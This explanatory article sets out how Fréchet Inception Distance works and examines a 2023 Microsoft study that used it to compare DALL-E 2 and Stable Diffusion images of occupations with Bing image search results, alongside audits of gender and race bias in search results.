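# Using Fréchet Inception Distance to compare AI-generated images with image search results for social prompts

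## Social prompts and how FID compares two sets of images

A text-to-image model is an AI system that generates a picture from a written description. If a user types "a doctor", the model produces a new image of a doctor each time. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both released in 2022, were among the first such systems to reach a wide public. These models learn from enormous collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and can reproduce its patterns of who appears in which role. Newer models have this problem too. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested six text-to-image models and found that on average 25.9% of the photographs from the proprietary models were biased. The rate was higher when those models produced storyboards or comics.

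Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how different two sets of images are. A lower score means that the sets are more alike. Engineers mostly use FID to rank image generators, but some researchers use it to compare the pictures a model makes for a prompt such as "female doctor" with the pictures a search engine returns for the same words. Whether a low score is related to a lack of bias depends on what the score is calculated from.

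### Prompts that ask for people

A social prompt asks for people or social settings. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) used four kinds: the bare word "person", occupations, personality traits ("an energetic person") and everyday situations ("breakfast in Ethiopia"). For occupations, it used both neutral prompts, which name no gender, race or age ("a doctor"), and expanded prompts, which add a demographic word ("a female doctor", "a black author" or "a junior biologist").

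The two kinds of prompt suit two different questions about bias. One question is who appears in the images. It is measured by the representation share, the fraction of images that show people perceived as belonging to a given group. If a model makes 100 pictures for "a doctor" and viewers see a woman in 30 of them, the representation share of women is 30%. The measure relies on perception because the people in the pictures do not exist and so have no actual gender or race to look up. A study can only record what annotators, or a classifier used in their place, see in the image.

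The other question is how well the model depicts each group. A quality disparity is a difference between groups in how good or varied the generated images are. Suppose the user changes the prompt to "a female doctor" and gets 100 pictures, all of women because the prompt asked for them. The hands may be mangled, or many of the faces may look nearly the same, while "a male doctor" yields clean and varied pictures. Counting the women would not reveal this disparity. A model can also produce equally good pictures of men and women on request but return only men for "a doctor".

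Naik and Nushi give reasons for studying both neutral and expanded prompts. Neutral prompts show what a model produces when nobody has tried to steer it. This matters beyond image generation because other software may use the model's internal representations for tasks such as classification, where no user is present to add a corrective word. Expanded prompts test a remedy similar to the way search engines commonly diversify their results. If the model leaves women out, a user can ask for women, though this is less useful if the resulting images are worse.

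They counted who appeared in the generated images and used FID to measure how well the models depicted each gender. For this, they collected image search results for prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" and computed the FID between those results and the generated images. "Quality" here means resemblance to the reference set, which is the search results. A sharp, well-composed generated image can therefore still raise the score if the search results look different.

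### Labour statistics, search results and generated images

A researcher could compare at least three distributions for any occupation, and Naik and Nushi compare these three: the people who hold the job, according to labour statistics; the images a search engine returns for the job's name; and the images a model generates for it. Their labour statistics came from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they cover only the United States. Each distribution gives a representation share, such as the fraction of women among chief executives, and a researcher can then subtract one share from another.

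FID compares two sets of images, so it can compare generated images with search results. It cannot compare either of them with labour statistics, which are a table of percentages, unless somebody first assembles a set of photographs that matches those statistics. An FID score against search results therefore doesn't measure how closely the generated images match the actual workforce, which is easy to forget when the same study also reports labour figures.

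### From two folders of images to one number

FID compares two sets of images in four steps, which *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) describes in detail. FID resizes the images, extracts their features, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set's features, and measures the distance between the two distributions.

**Resizing.** Every image has to be resized to 299 by 299 pixels, because the next step uses Inception-v3, an image classification network trained on images of that size. The resizing method can change the score. A program should blur an image slightly before shrinking it, and blur it more for larger reductions, or fine detail turns into jagged artefacts. The resizing functions in two widely used FID programs did not make that adjustment. Parmar and colleagues shrank a set of face photographs once with a careful method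 and once with one of these functions, then computed the FID between the two versions. The result was 4.36, though it should have been close to 0 because the photographs were the same.

File compression had a larger effect. The same team saved face photographs, 256 pixels on a side, both losslessly and as JPEGs at a common quality setting (75 out of 100). The two versions look alike, but the FID between them was about 21. StyleGAN2, a strong image generator of the time, scored around 3 on the same collection of faces. In another test, the reference photographs of churches were already JPEGs, and slightly compressing the generated images improved the generator's score from 4.00 to 3.48.

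These results matter for comparisons with image search because pictures from the web come in many sizes and are very often JPEGs, whereas a researcher may well save a model's output in a lossless format. Some of the distance between the two sets could then come from file formats. In principle, re-saving the model's pictures as JPEGs could reduce the distance without changing who or what they show. It is hard to say whether this matters much for social prompts, since the distances there may be far larger than 21, but a careful study would process both sets in the same way and name the software it used.

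**Features.** The program then feeds each resized image to Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes 2,048 numbers from the image, called the Inception features, which its final layer would normally turn into scores for categories such as "burrito" or "Dungeness crab". FID skips that layer and uses the features as a summary of the picture. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes essentially this method as the one behind the great majority of published FID scores, and uses it so that its own scores are comparable with others.

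**Mean and covariance.** Each folder is now a table with one row per image and 2,048 columns. FID does not compare the rows one by one. It reduces the table to two summaries, for which *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) writes out the formulas. With N images, and with F(Xi) for the features of image number i, they are:

μ = (1/N) × the sum over all images of F(Xi)

Σ = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum over all images of (F(Xi) − μ)(F(Xi) − μ)ᵀ

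The mean, μ, is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature, that describes the typical picture in the set. The covariance, Σ, is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so multiplying the column by the row gives a table of this size.) The diagonal entries are the variances, which measure how widely each feature varies from picture to picture. Every other entry shows whether two features tend to rise and fall together. There are 2,096,128 pairs of features, which is one reason the score needs many images to become stable.

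**The distance.** The last step puts the two means and the two covariances into one formula:

FID = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^(1/2))

In words:

- μr and μg are the mean features of the reference set and of the generated set. The r stands for "real", the usual name for reference images.
- ||μr − μg||² is the squared distance between the two means: subtract one list from the other, square each of the 2,048 differences, and add up the squares.
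- Σr and Σg are the covariance tables of the reference set and of the generated set.
- Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal.
- (ΣrΣg)^(1/2) is a matrix square root. One multiplies the two covariance tables by the rules of matrix multiplication and then finds the table that, multiplied by itself, gives that product.

Some authors write the square root in a more symmetrical form, (Σr^(1/2)ΣgΣr^(1/2))^(1/2). Its trace is the same, so the score is too.

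### The formula with one feature

The formula is easier to grasp if each picture has a single feature instead of 2,048. Say that the reference set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated set a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the variances are 1 and 4.) Then:

FID = (3 − 5)² + (1 + 4 − 2 × √(1 × 4)) = 4 + 1 = 5

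With one feature, the second bracket always simplifies to the squared difference of the standard deviations, here (1 − 2)² = 1. The full calculation is therefore (3 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. Four of the five points come from the difference of 2 units between the averages of the generated and reference pictures. The remaining point comes from the difference in spread, because the generated pictures vary twice as much as the reference pictures.

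We can also get the same 5 by sorting both sets from lowest to highest and pairing the pictures by rank. The middle picture of the reference set, at 3, is paired with the middle picture of the generated set, at 5, a gap of 2. One standard deviation above the middle, 4 is paired with 7, a gap of 3. One standard deviation below, 2 is paired with 3, a gap of 1. The squared gaps, averaged over the whole of both bell curves, come to 5, and no other pairing gives a smaller average. FID is this smallest possible average squared gap, calculated for bell curves in 2,048 dimensions. Mathematicians call it the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions.

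The example also shows that a single score omits how the two sets differ. Two sets with the same mean, and with standard deviations of 1 and about 3.24, would also score 5, although they differ only in spread. The score would still be 5 if the reference and generated sets were swapped. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) makes the general point that FID cannot show whether the generated images are more or less varied than the reference images, because the order of the two sets doesn't affect the score. This is a serious gap for a study of how a model depicts women or men, since too little variety (the same face again and again) is one of the faults such a study is meant to detect.

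With two features, FID also depends on how they vary together. Suppose each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, so neither differs on its own. In the reference set the two vary independently, but in the generated set they have a correlation of 0.8, so a picture that is high on one is usually high on the other. The formula then gives about 0.42. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries of the covariance table. If features existed for a white coat and a hospital corridor, a model that always put the two together would differ from a reference set where they occur separately, even if coats and corridors were each as common in one set as in the other.

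Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found differences in both average and spread when they compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The FID was 14.6. They split this score into parts, one for each direction in the feature space, where a direction is a weighted mixture of the 2,048 features. A single direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted for 24.0% of the total, and the generated pictures were simpler on average. The next largest direction accounted for 3.8% and had to do with brightness, weather and whether the scene was indoors. The averages agreed along this direction, but the variance among the generated pictures was only 0.56 times that of the photographs. The ordinary score adds all the parts together, so it shows "*that* they differ but not *where*", as Lee and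 Kim put it.

### Where the score came from

The Fréchet distance is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet and was not developed for images. According to Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Fréchet published a paper in 1957 on the distance between two probability laws, which treated the case of one variable and contains the pairing idea above. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, extended the result to any number of variables and gave the formula used today. They also showed that the covariance part is itself a proper distance between covariance tables, so the separation into an average part and a spread part is built into the mathematics.

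Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) applied the formula to images in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The paper is mainly about a way to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, and they needed to measure whether the training had worked. The existing measure, the Inception Score, used only generated images, so they replaced it with a comparison of real and generated images in the feature space of Inception-v3. Ideally the comparison would cover the two distributions in full, but they used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, because it assumes the least beyond the mean and covariance. The score therefore can't detect differences between two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance.

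"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." tested FID on deliberately damaged pictures from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The tests added noise, blurred the images, pasted black rectangles over them, twisted them into swirls, turned random pixels black or white, and replaced a quarter, a half or three quarters of the faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures. In all six tests, FID rose steadily as the damage grew, while the Inception Score wavered, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved the wrong way. The paper then used FID to evaluate GANs. On CelebA, for instance, one type of GAN scored 12.5 with the paper's training method and 21.4 without it.

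This is good evidence that FID responds to noise, blur and foreign objects. It is not evidence about demographics, because none of the six tests was designed to change the mix of genders, races or ages among the faces. FID is computed from two folders of images, without labels indicating that a picture shows a woman, a Black person or someone over 60. A score like "FID for female doctors" is specific to female doctors only because the researcher chose which pictures went into each folder, usually by means of the prompt. If a folder holds pictures of both men and women, the formula does not separate them. Differences between groups can still affect the score, but only to the extent that they change the Inception features.

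### Why no score counts as "close"

FID has no natural unit. A representation share of 30% means 30 pictures in 100 for any model or occupation, whereas an FID of 30 is a sum of squared differences between the activations of a particular neural network, which have no unit themselves. Doubling every feature would make each FID four times as large without any change in the pictures. The scale also depends on the network. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the same distance can vary by orders of magnitude when computed with features from different networks. Because FID is a squared quantity, a score of 40 corresponds to twice the distance of a score of 10, not four times.

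This hardly matters for ranking generators, because everyone uses the same reference images, software and number of pictures, and the lowest score wins. Even then, small gaps mean little. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred networks for *The FID Lottery* and advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. It matters more when someone reads a score on its own and wants to know whether, for example, 60 is close. The scores below come from quite different pairs of image sets, and no single cutoff would separate the pairs that are alike from those that are not.

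| The two sets of images | FID | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One-step generator and ImageNet training photographs | 0.72 | Yang and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation and training photographs, all real | 1.68 | Yang and colleagues |
| Real CIFAR pictures, 25,000 in each set | 1.99 | Chen |
| The same face photographs, resized in two ways | 4.36 | Parmar and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO photographs | 14.6 | Lee and Kim |
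| The same face photographs, with and without JPEG compression | about 21 | Parmar and colleagues |
| Real CIFAR pictures, 2,000 in each set | 24.3 | Chen |
| 512 real ImageNet photographs and an ImageNet reference set | 58.6 | Chen |

Two sets of images with identical means and covariances have an FID of zero, but two different sets of real photographs do not reach it. Small sets of real photographs score far above zero because the score's error grows as the number of images shrinks. A generator's images have also scored closer to the training photographs than new real photographs did. Yang and colleagues call this a paradox, since people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

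FID also depends on the reference set. Parmar and colleagues scored versions of StyleGAN2 trained on several collections and got 2.98 for photographs of human faces, 5.13 for cats, 20.16 for dogs and 65.32 for faces from works of art. The collections differ in size as well as content, so these scores don't show that StyleGAN2 is twenty times worse at painted faces. Similarly, if generated nurses score 150 against search results for nurses, and generated roofers score 200 against search results for roofers, the two scores aren't directly comparable because they use different reference sets. The search results for roofers may simply be more varied.

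A reference score can help readers interpret an FID. For artificial medical scans, the meaning of a raw FID depends on how much real scans vary, so *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports two reference values beside every score. One is the FID between two batches of real scans from the same class. The other is the FID between a batch of healthy scans and a batch of scans that show disease. Yang and colleagues instead divide the generator's score by the score that real validation images get in the same feature space, so that 1 means "as close as real images are". On that scale, the 0.72 in the table becomes about 0.43. When they averaged the ratio over six feature spaces, their best result was 1.89, which fits much better with what people see.

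The medical scheme would carry over to social prompts with little effort. A researcher could split the search results for "female doctor" into two halves and compute the FID between them to measure the distance between sets from the same source. The FID between the search results for "female doctor" and "male doctor" would then measure the distance between two groups that the search engine separates. The researcher could interpret the score for generated images of female doctors by checking whether it falls between these two values or outside them. All of the sets would need to contain the same number of images, because set size also affects FID.

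## The 2023 study of generated occupations and image search results

Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi, both at Microsoft, presented their study at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montréal in August 2023. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALL-E 2 from its API (the service through which other programs use its models) on 12 May 2026. OpenAI now directs developers to the GPT Image 2.6 family. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have released successors to Stable Diffusion v1.

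*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that text-to-image models still reproduce gender stereotypes, mostly showing women in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. There is less evidence about OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often the system blocks violent, sexual and other forbidden images, but gives no figures on who appears when a user asks for "a doctor". Neither document updates the 2023 FID scores, which describe two old models.

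### How they made and sorted the pictures

Naik and Nushi took most of their occupations from *An Image of Society* (2021), an audit of image search results, and adjusted the list to fit the jobs in the 2022 labour statistics. Their appendix lists 42 occupations, including electrician, roofer, receptionist and nurse. The text gives the total as 44 in one place and 43 in another, so a reader can't be certain which jobs went into each result.

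The researchers tried four prompt wordings and gave each model the one that worked better for producing a real human face that was easy to see. They used "a portrait of a [prompt]" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of a [prompt]" for Stable Diffusion. Judging by the paper's examples, the search queries were just "male doctor" and "female doctor". A portrait usually shows a head and shoulders with little around them, and this alone could make DALL-E 2's pictures less like ordinary search results. The difference in wording is also a reason not to compare the two models' scores with each other.

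The study used the first 50 images that showed people for a neutral prompt and 250 for an expanded prompt. It used fewer images for neutral prompts because people labelled those, while software labelled the rest. (Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, mentions 500 generated images where the paper has 50.) To find images of people, the researchers ran every picture through a Microsoft image-analysis service and looked for a detected face or a tag such as "man", "girl" or "child".

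Some occupations failed at this stage. The prompts "a garbage collector" and "a truck driver" tended to produce bins and trucks, photographers had cameras in front of their faces, and tax collectors came out as caricatures. The researchers left these occupations out of their analysis of neutral prompts. Truck drivers and photographers still appear in the FID charts, presumably because adding "male" or "female" to the prompt produced enough visible people.

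Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the gender, race and age of the people in each picture for a neutral prompt. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. For the expanded prompts, the researchers used FairFace, a classifier trained on about 108,000 photographs of faces in seven racial groups, and checked its labels against the human ones for each occupation. The two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly on gender, with correlations of 1 for DALL-E 2 and 0.99 for Stable Diffusion, and somewhat less well on whether people were white (0.87 and 0.89). They also agreed closely on who was Black. The other racial groups had too few pictures to run the check.

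### What the generated pictures had to resemble

The reference set came from the Bing Image Search API, which let a program query Microsoft's search engine and collect the results. The March 2023 preprint mentions only "an online Image Search API", but the conference version identifies it as Bing.

The study has FID scores for gender but not for race or age. It generated pictures for prompts such as "a black author" and "a junior biologist", but its search images covered only gendered queries.

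Naik and Nushi present FID as a measure of image quality, not of representation. They report the scores under the heading "Image Quality Evaluation", and in the caption to their main example they equate a lower score with better pictures. In the captions to the appendix charts, they describe a lower score more literally, as closeness to "real-world images from Image Search".

### Better scores for the usual gender

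Apart from "a few outliers", FID was lower (better) when the prompt asked for the gender that dominates the job. For DALL-E 2, it was lower for men as CEOs, crane operators, roofers and bus drivers, and for women as nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and administrative assistants. For example, DALL-E 2's pictures of female roofers resembled search results for female roofers less than its pictures of male roofers resembled search results for male roofers.

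The paper uses "dominates" in two slightly different senses. The results section refers to male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, whereas the summary table refers to the gender that the model shows most often for the neutral prompt. The two match for most jobs, but they could differ for jobs such as pilot and police officer, where Stable Diffusion showed more women than the labour statistics would suggest. The paper describes the pattern in words only for DALL-E 2 and presents the Stable Diffusion results in a chart.

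The charts are not much help. Each model has one chart, with unnumbered bars for women and men in each occupation. The DALL-E 2 chart covers 24 occupations and the Stable Diffusion chart 23, a little over half of the full list, and the paper gives no reason for the selection. Neither chart includes doctors, although the paper uses "male doctor" and "female doctor" as its examples of search queries. The DALL-E 2 chart includes nurse practitioners but not nurses, although the text cites nurses as part of the pattern.

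The scale is stranger, because both axes run from 0 to 0.6 while the scores the paper prints for announcers run from 164 to 237. One possible explanation is that the charts use a different layer of the Inception network. A common FID program, *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, has this option for people with fewer than 2,048 images, but according to its documentation, the resulting scores have a different magnitude and may no longer track visual quality. Another possibility is that each bar shows one gender's share of the two scores added together. For announcers, that would give 237 / (237 + 164) = 0.59 for women and 0.41 for men, which would just fit on the axes. Both explanations are guesses. If the second is right, the charts show how unequal the two scores are for each occupation, but not how far either set is from the search results.

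The paper mentions "a few" outliers but doesn't name or count them. A count would have been useful even without exact scores. If gender had nothing to do with which of the two scores was lower, about half of the 24 occupations in the DALL-E 2 chart would fit the pattern by chance, and at least 18 would fit only about 1% of the time. So if "a few" means six or fewer, chance is a poor explanation. Anything that differs consistently between the usual and the unusual gender could still have produced the pattern, including something in the search results.

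### Pictures of the wrong gender

The models in the 2023 study didn't always draw the gender that the prompt asked for, and they failed most often when the request went against the stereotype. According to the FairFace labels, Stable Diffusion drew women in 60% of its pictures for "a male administrative assistant", 53% for "a male receptionist" and 25% for "a male housekeeper". It drew men in 24% of its pictures for "a female police officer" and 19% for "a female roofer".

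With 250 pictures per prompt, a rate of 60% means that about 150 of the "male administrative assistants" were women. If those pictures were kept, and the study does not mention removing any, then most of the pictures compared with search results for male administrative assistants showed women. A poor FID score for that prompt could mean that the model ignored the word "male", even if its pictures were sharp and varied. Administrative assistants, housekeepers and roofers are all in the Stable Diffusion chart.

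DALL-E 2 followed instructions better. About 5% of its pictures for "male childcare worker" or "male primary school teacher" showed women, and at least 5% of those for "female security guard" and "female custodian" showed men. Errors at that rate seem too rare to explain a large gap in FID, so DALL-E 2's results are better evidence that the scores differ for some reason other than pictures showing the wrong gender.

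Both models also sometimes got the race or age in the prompt wrong. At least 9% of DALL-E 2's pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" showed white people. For "a Middle Eastern special ed teacher", 17% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed white people and 21% showed Indian people. About 4% of DALL-E 2's pictures for "junior receptionists" showed seniors.

### The announcer

The only FID values in the paper are for DALL-E 2's pictures of announcers:

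| Prompt | FID | The authors' comment on the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a portrait of an announcer" | 201 | Mostly men |
| "a portrait of a female announcer" | 237 | Women, but with a new racial bias |
| "a portrait of a male announcer" | 164 | More racial variety than the female set |

In the example, the neutral prompt returns mostly men, so a user might add "female". This returns women but raises the FID score from 201 to 237. Adding "male" instead lowers it to 164. The 73-point gap between women and men looks very large partly because FID is a squared distance. Taking square roots gives distances of about 15.4 for women and 12.8 for men, a difference of 20%.

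DALL-E 2's images of female announcers vary less than the search results, and most of the women appear to be East Asian. Naik and Nushi suggest that this lack of variety "may in fact be one of the main factors" behind the worse scores for women. More generally, according to Microsoft's blog post, adding a word like "female" to a prompt can make the output more diverse but often reduces its variety and quality.

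The explanation is plausible, because FID penalises a set that varies less than its reference set, and the male announcers, who were more racially varied, scored better. The evidence for it is a sample of the pictures, printed next to a sample of search results for "female announcer". The paper doesn't report how many of the 250 pictures show East Asian women, or measure variety for either gender. The researchers could have used FairFace to get the count, but they couldn't check its accuracy for some groups, including East Asian faces.

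Even if the female announcers are less varied, that may not be what raised the score. The two sets could also differ in clothing, microphones, backgrounds, framing or drawing errors, all of which can affect the Inception features. Reporting the average and spread parts of each score separately would have been a fairly easy way to check whether the women's extra 73 points came mainly from the spread. Another option was to recompute the score on a subset of the female announcers with the same racial mix as the search results, and compare it with the score of a random subset of equal size.

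The neutral score is harder to interpret. It is 37 points higher than the 164 for "male announcer", even though most of the people in the neutral pictures are men. The paper doesn't identify the search results used for this score. They may have come from the query "announcer", which probably returned both men and women, so a mostly male set would be further from them. They may equally have been the male results, the female results or the two combined. The number of pictures may also differ, since the study collected 50 for a neutral prompt and 250 for a gendered one, and FID tends to rise as sets get smaller. The safest comparison is between 237 and 164, because both scores used the same design, although their reference sets also differ.

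It is also only one occupation. The authors picked it to illustrate a discrepancy, so it may well be one of the larger ones.

### Counting the people

Most of the paper is about representation shares, where the results are much firmer. For the single word "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men, while Stable Diffusion's showed 66% women and 28% men. At least 70% of the people were white for both models. DALL-E 2's images showed nobody who appeared East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and Stable Diffusion's showed nobody who appeared Latino or Middle Eastern. These shares are rough because there were 50 pictures per model, which gives a share of 70% a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

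For occupations, Naik and Nushi compared the shares with US labour statistics:

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations where the share of women was within 5 points of the statistics | 8 of 43 | 7 of 43 |
| Correlation with the statistics, share of women | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the statistics, share of white people | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the statistics, share of Black people | 0.30 | 0.51 |
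| Occupations with no Black people in any picture | 72% | 37% |

The high correlation (0.84) and the low count (8 out of 43) in the top two rows are compatible, because a correlation only measures how closely the shares rise together along a straight line. Suppose women hold 30%, 50% and 70% of three jobs, and a model draws them in 5%, 50% and 95% of its pictures. The correlation is 1, though two of the shares are off by 25 points. The real models had similar errors at the extremes. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers.

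Within 5 points is a strict test for 50 pictures, and even an unbiased model would often fail it by chance. If women and men hold a job in equal numbers and a model draws each half of the time, the share of women in a batch of 50 pictures would be within 5 points of the true share only about 52% of the time. For more lopsided jobs, it would be within 5 points more often. A model that matched the workforce would therefore pass in at least 22 or so of the 43 occupations. The real models passed in 8 and 7, which small samples don't explain.

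The errors also went in both directions. DALL-E 2 showed too few women as technical writers, opticians, bartenders and bus drivers, and too many as primary school teachers and telemarketers. Stable Diffusion showed too few women as telemarketers and too many as pilots, police officers and authors. According to the study, a match with labour statistics wouldn't make a model fair, because the workforce is itself biased. It would only suggest that the model isn't making matters worse.

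The study also tested 63 personality traits, using only DALL-E 2 because Stable Diffusion often produced pictures without people. For 14 of the traits, including "intelligent", "rational", "decisive" and "gullible", every picture showed a man. Women were at least as common as men for only five traits: "sensitive", "affectionate", "harmonious", "supportive" and "warm".

None of these counts depends on search images or Inception features, and nobody could recover them from the FID scores for gendered prompts.

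### Countries, compared without FID

For everyday situations, the researchers used a different method, which is easy to confuse with FID because it also measures the distance between two sets of images. They generated 250 pictures for a prompt such as "a wedding" and 250 for the same prompt with a country added, such as "a wedding in Nigeria". They used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Then they averaged the embeddings in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They did this for 12 countries, the two most populous on each continent except Antarctica.

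This calculation compares two sets of images from the same model and uses no search results. The distance indicates which country's weddings look most like the weddings the model generates when the prompt doesn't name a country. Unlike FID, it ignores spread, so two sets with the same average embedding have a distance of zero even if one shows the same scene 250 times.

In the tables in Naik and Nushi's preprint, the distance between Stable Diffusion's default wedding images and its images of weddings in a named country was 0.02 for the United States, 0.07 for Germany, 0.27 for India and 0.33 for Nigeria. DALL-E 2 had the same ordering with smaller differences between countries, from 0.02 for the United States to 0.18 for Nigeria and 0.21 for Ethiopia. Kitchens showed one of the largest differences for Stable Diffusion, at 0.01 for the United States and 0.37 for Ethiopia. Across all situations,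 Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were furthest from the default in both models. The closest country was most often Germany for DALL-E 2 and the United States for Stable Diffusion.

For "gym", Stable Diffusion's distances were 0.03 or less for every country. Gyms may look alike everywhere, or the country's name may have had no effect on the generated images. The distance can't distinguish between these explanations, just as an FID score can't distinguish a badly drawn roofer from one of the wrong gender.

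This part of the study uses search images only once, in a side-by-side display of pictures for "office in Ethiopia". Both models generated much poorer surroundings than the search results showed. This is a visual judgement without a score, but it shows how the images differed, which neither FID nor the CLIP distance could do.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper gives the number of generated images but not the number of search images. This is probably its most serious gap, because FID depends on the size of both sets. According to Microsoft's *Image Search API v7 query parameters*, a Bing request returned 35 images by default and 150 at most, so collecting 250 would have taken more than one request, and later pages could repeat some of the same pictures. If "male nurse" yielded fewer usable results than "female nurse", the difference in set size could by itself have made the male score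 worse. It is also unclear whether 250 generated images are enough.

The paper also doesn't report the search settings. The service could restrict results to photographs, faces, heads and shoulders, or a particular country. Without the photograph filter, clip art and line drawings could enter the reference set, and realistic generated pictures would then score worse because they didn't resemble the drawings. The paper describes a check for people in the generated pictures but doesn't mention one for the search results. It also doesn't mention a check that results for "female roofer" showed women.

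Nobody counted the people in the Bing pictures either. The study compares its representation shares with image search figures from *An Image of Society*, which used Google in 2020. The charts of women's shares and the FID scores therefore use different search results.

The researchers report no error bars, and there is no sign that they generated a second batch of images to see how much the scores would change. They don't name the FID software or describe how they resized and saved the images. They also report no score for one batch of search images against another. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the score of 164 for male announcers is close to the best possible for sets of that size.

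Other researchers can no longer fill these gaps by repeating the study in its original form, because Microsoft retired the public Bing search APIs on 11 August 2025 and OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its API nine months later. Anyone with the original image folders could still compute most of the missing figures in an afternoon.

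## What image search results represent

Naik and Nushi describe the pictures in their reference set as "real-world images", which could refer to several things. Some of the workers in an occupation appear in photographs online, along with many hired models. A search engine ranks a small fraction of those photographs first. A researcher then downloads some of the top results and may discard those that don't suit the study. FID compares the generated images only with the images that remain.

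Search results for a job can differ a lot from its workforce. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018) reports that women made up 23% of announcers in the United States but only 12% of the people in Google's results for "announcer". Websites may post fewer photographs of female announcers, or Google may rank those photographs lower. It is hard to tell which, because Google doesn't publish its ranking method and outsiders see only the combined effect. The ranking may also respond to users' clicks as well as to what publishers post.

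### Audits of searches for occupations

Many later audits build on *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), for which Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. They had three people label the gender of whoever appeared in each image, dropped occupations with unsuitable pictures, and compared the remaining 45 with US labour statistics. On average, an occupation with 50% women had about 45% women in its search results (95% confidence interval: 38.9% to 48.2%).

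They also found weaker evidence that search results exaggerate stereotypes, so that a mostly male job looks even more male. A statistical model with exaggeration fitted the data better than one without it, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

*An Image of Society* made the same comparison with 2020 data. It found that search results showed 42% women for an occupation that is 50% women, and 16% people of colour for an occupation that is 22% people of colour. The drop from the earlier estimate of 45% women doesn't show that search results got worse, because 42% is well inside the earlier confidence interval.

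In a much larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", in August 2020. They hired 6,392 people to label the faces, and could match 685 of the categories to occupations in US government statistics. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average was 0.08 (46% women) in the statistics and 0.15 (42.5% women) in the images.

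| Audit | When Google returned the images | Women in the workforce | Women in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | July 2013 | 50% | about 45% |
| Lam and colleagues | July to September 2018 | 46% | 40% |
| *An Image of Society* | 2020 | 50% | 42% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | August 2020 | 46% | 42.5% |

The audits agree fairly well on the average, but single occupations can be much further off. Lam and colleagues found women under-represented in 57% of 105 jobs and over-represented in 42%. Women were 10% of the people in results for chief executives, against 28% in reality, but 9% in results for plumbers, against 2%. The results were within 5 percentage points of the workforce for just 16% of jobs. DALL-E 2 passed the same test for 8 of 43 occupations, or 19%, so by this measure search results did no better than the image generator. (The comparison is rough, because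 the occupations and numbers of images differ.)

One finding suggests that image searches do not always exaggerate gender stereotypes. In the labour statistics, 38% of the jobs Lam's team studied had a workforce at least 80% male or 80% female, but only 21% of the image searches were that skewed. Errors by the software that labelled gender may explain part of this difference. It was right for 88% of a sample of search images. If it made mistakes equally often for men and women, and nobody corrected for them, a job with 10% women in its pictures would appear to have nearly 20%.

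All of these audits used Google, while the 2023 FID study used Bing. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied both search engines. They collected real image searches by 643 US residents, reran them from Boston in August 2022, and had people label the top results for 220 of them. They found no clear gender imbalance on either engine. But 67–72% of the Bing images showed people with one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale, and more than 80% of the images on both engines showed people who looked 40 or younger. Most of these searches were not about jobs (fashion was the largest category), so the findings don't contradict the occupational audits.

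### Patients, dishwashers and people called Baker

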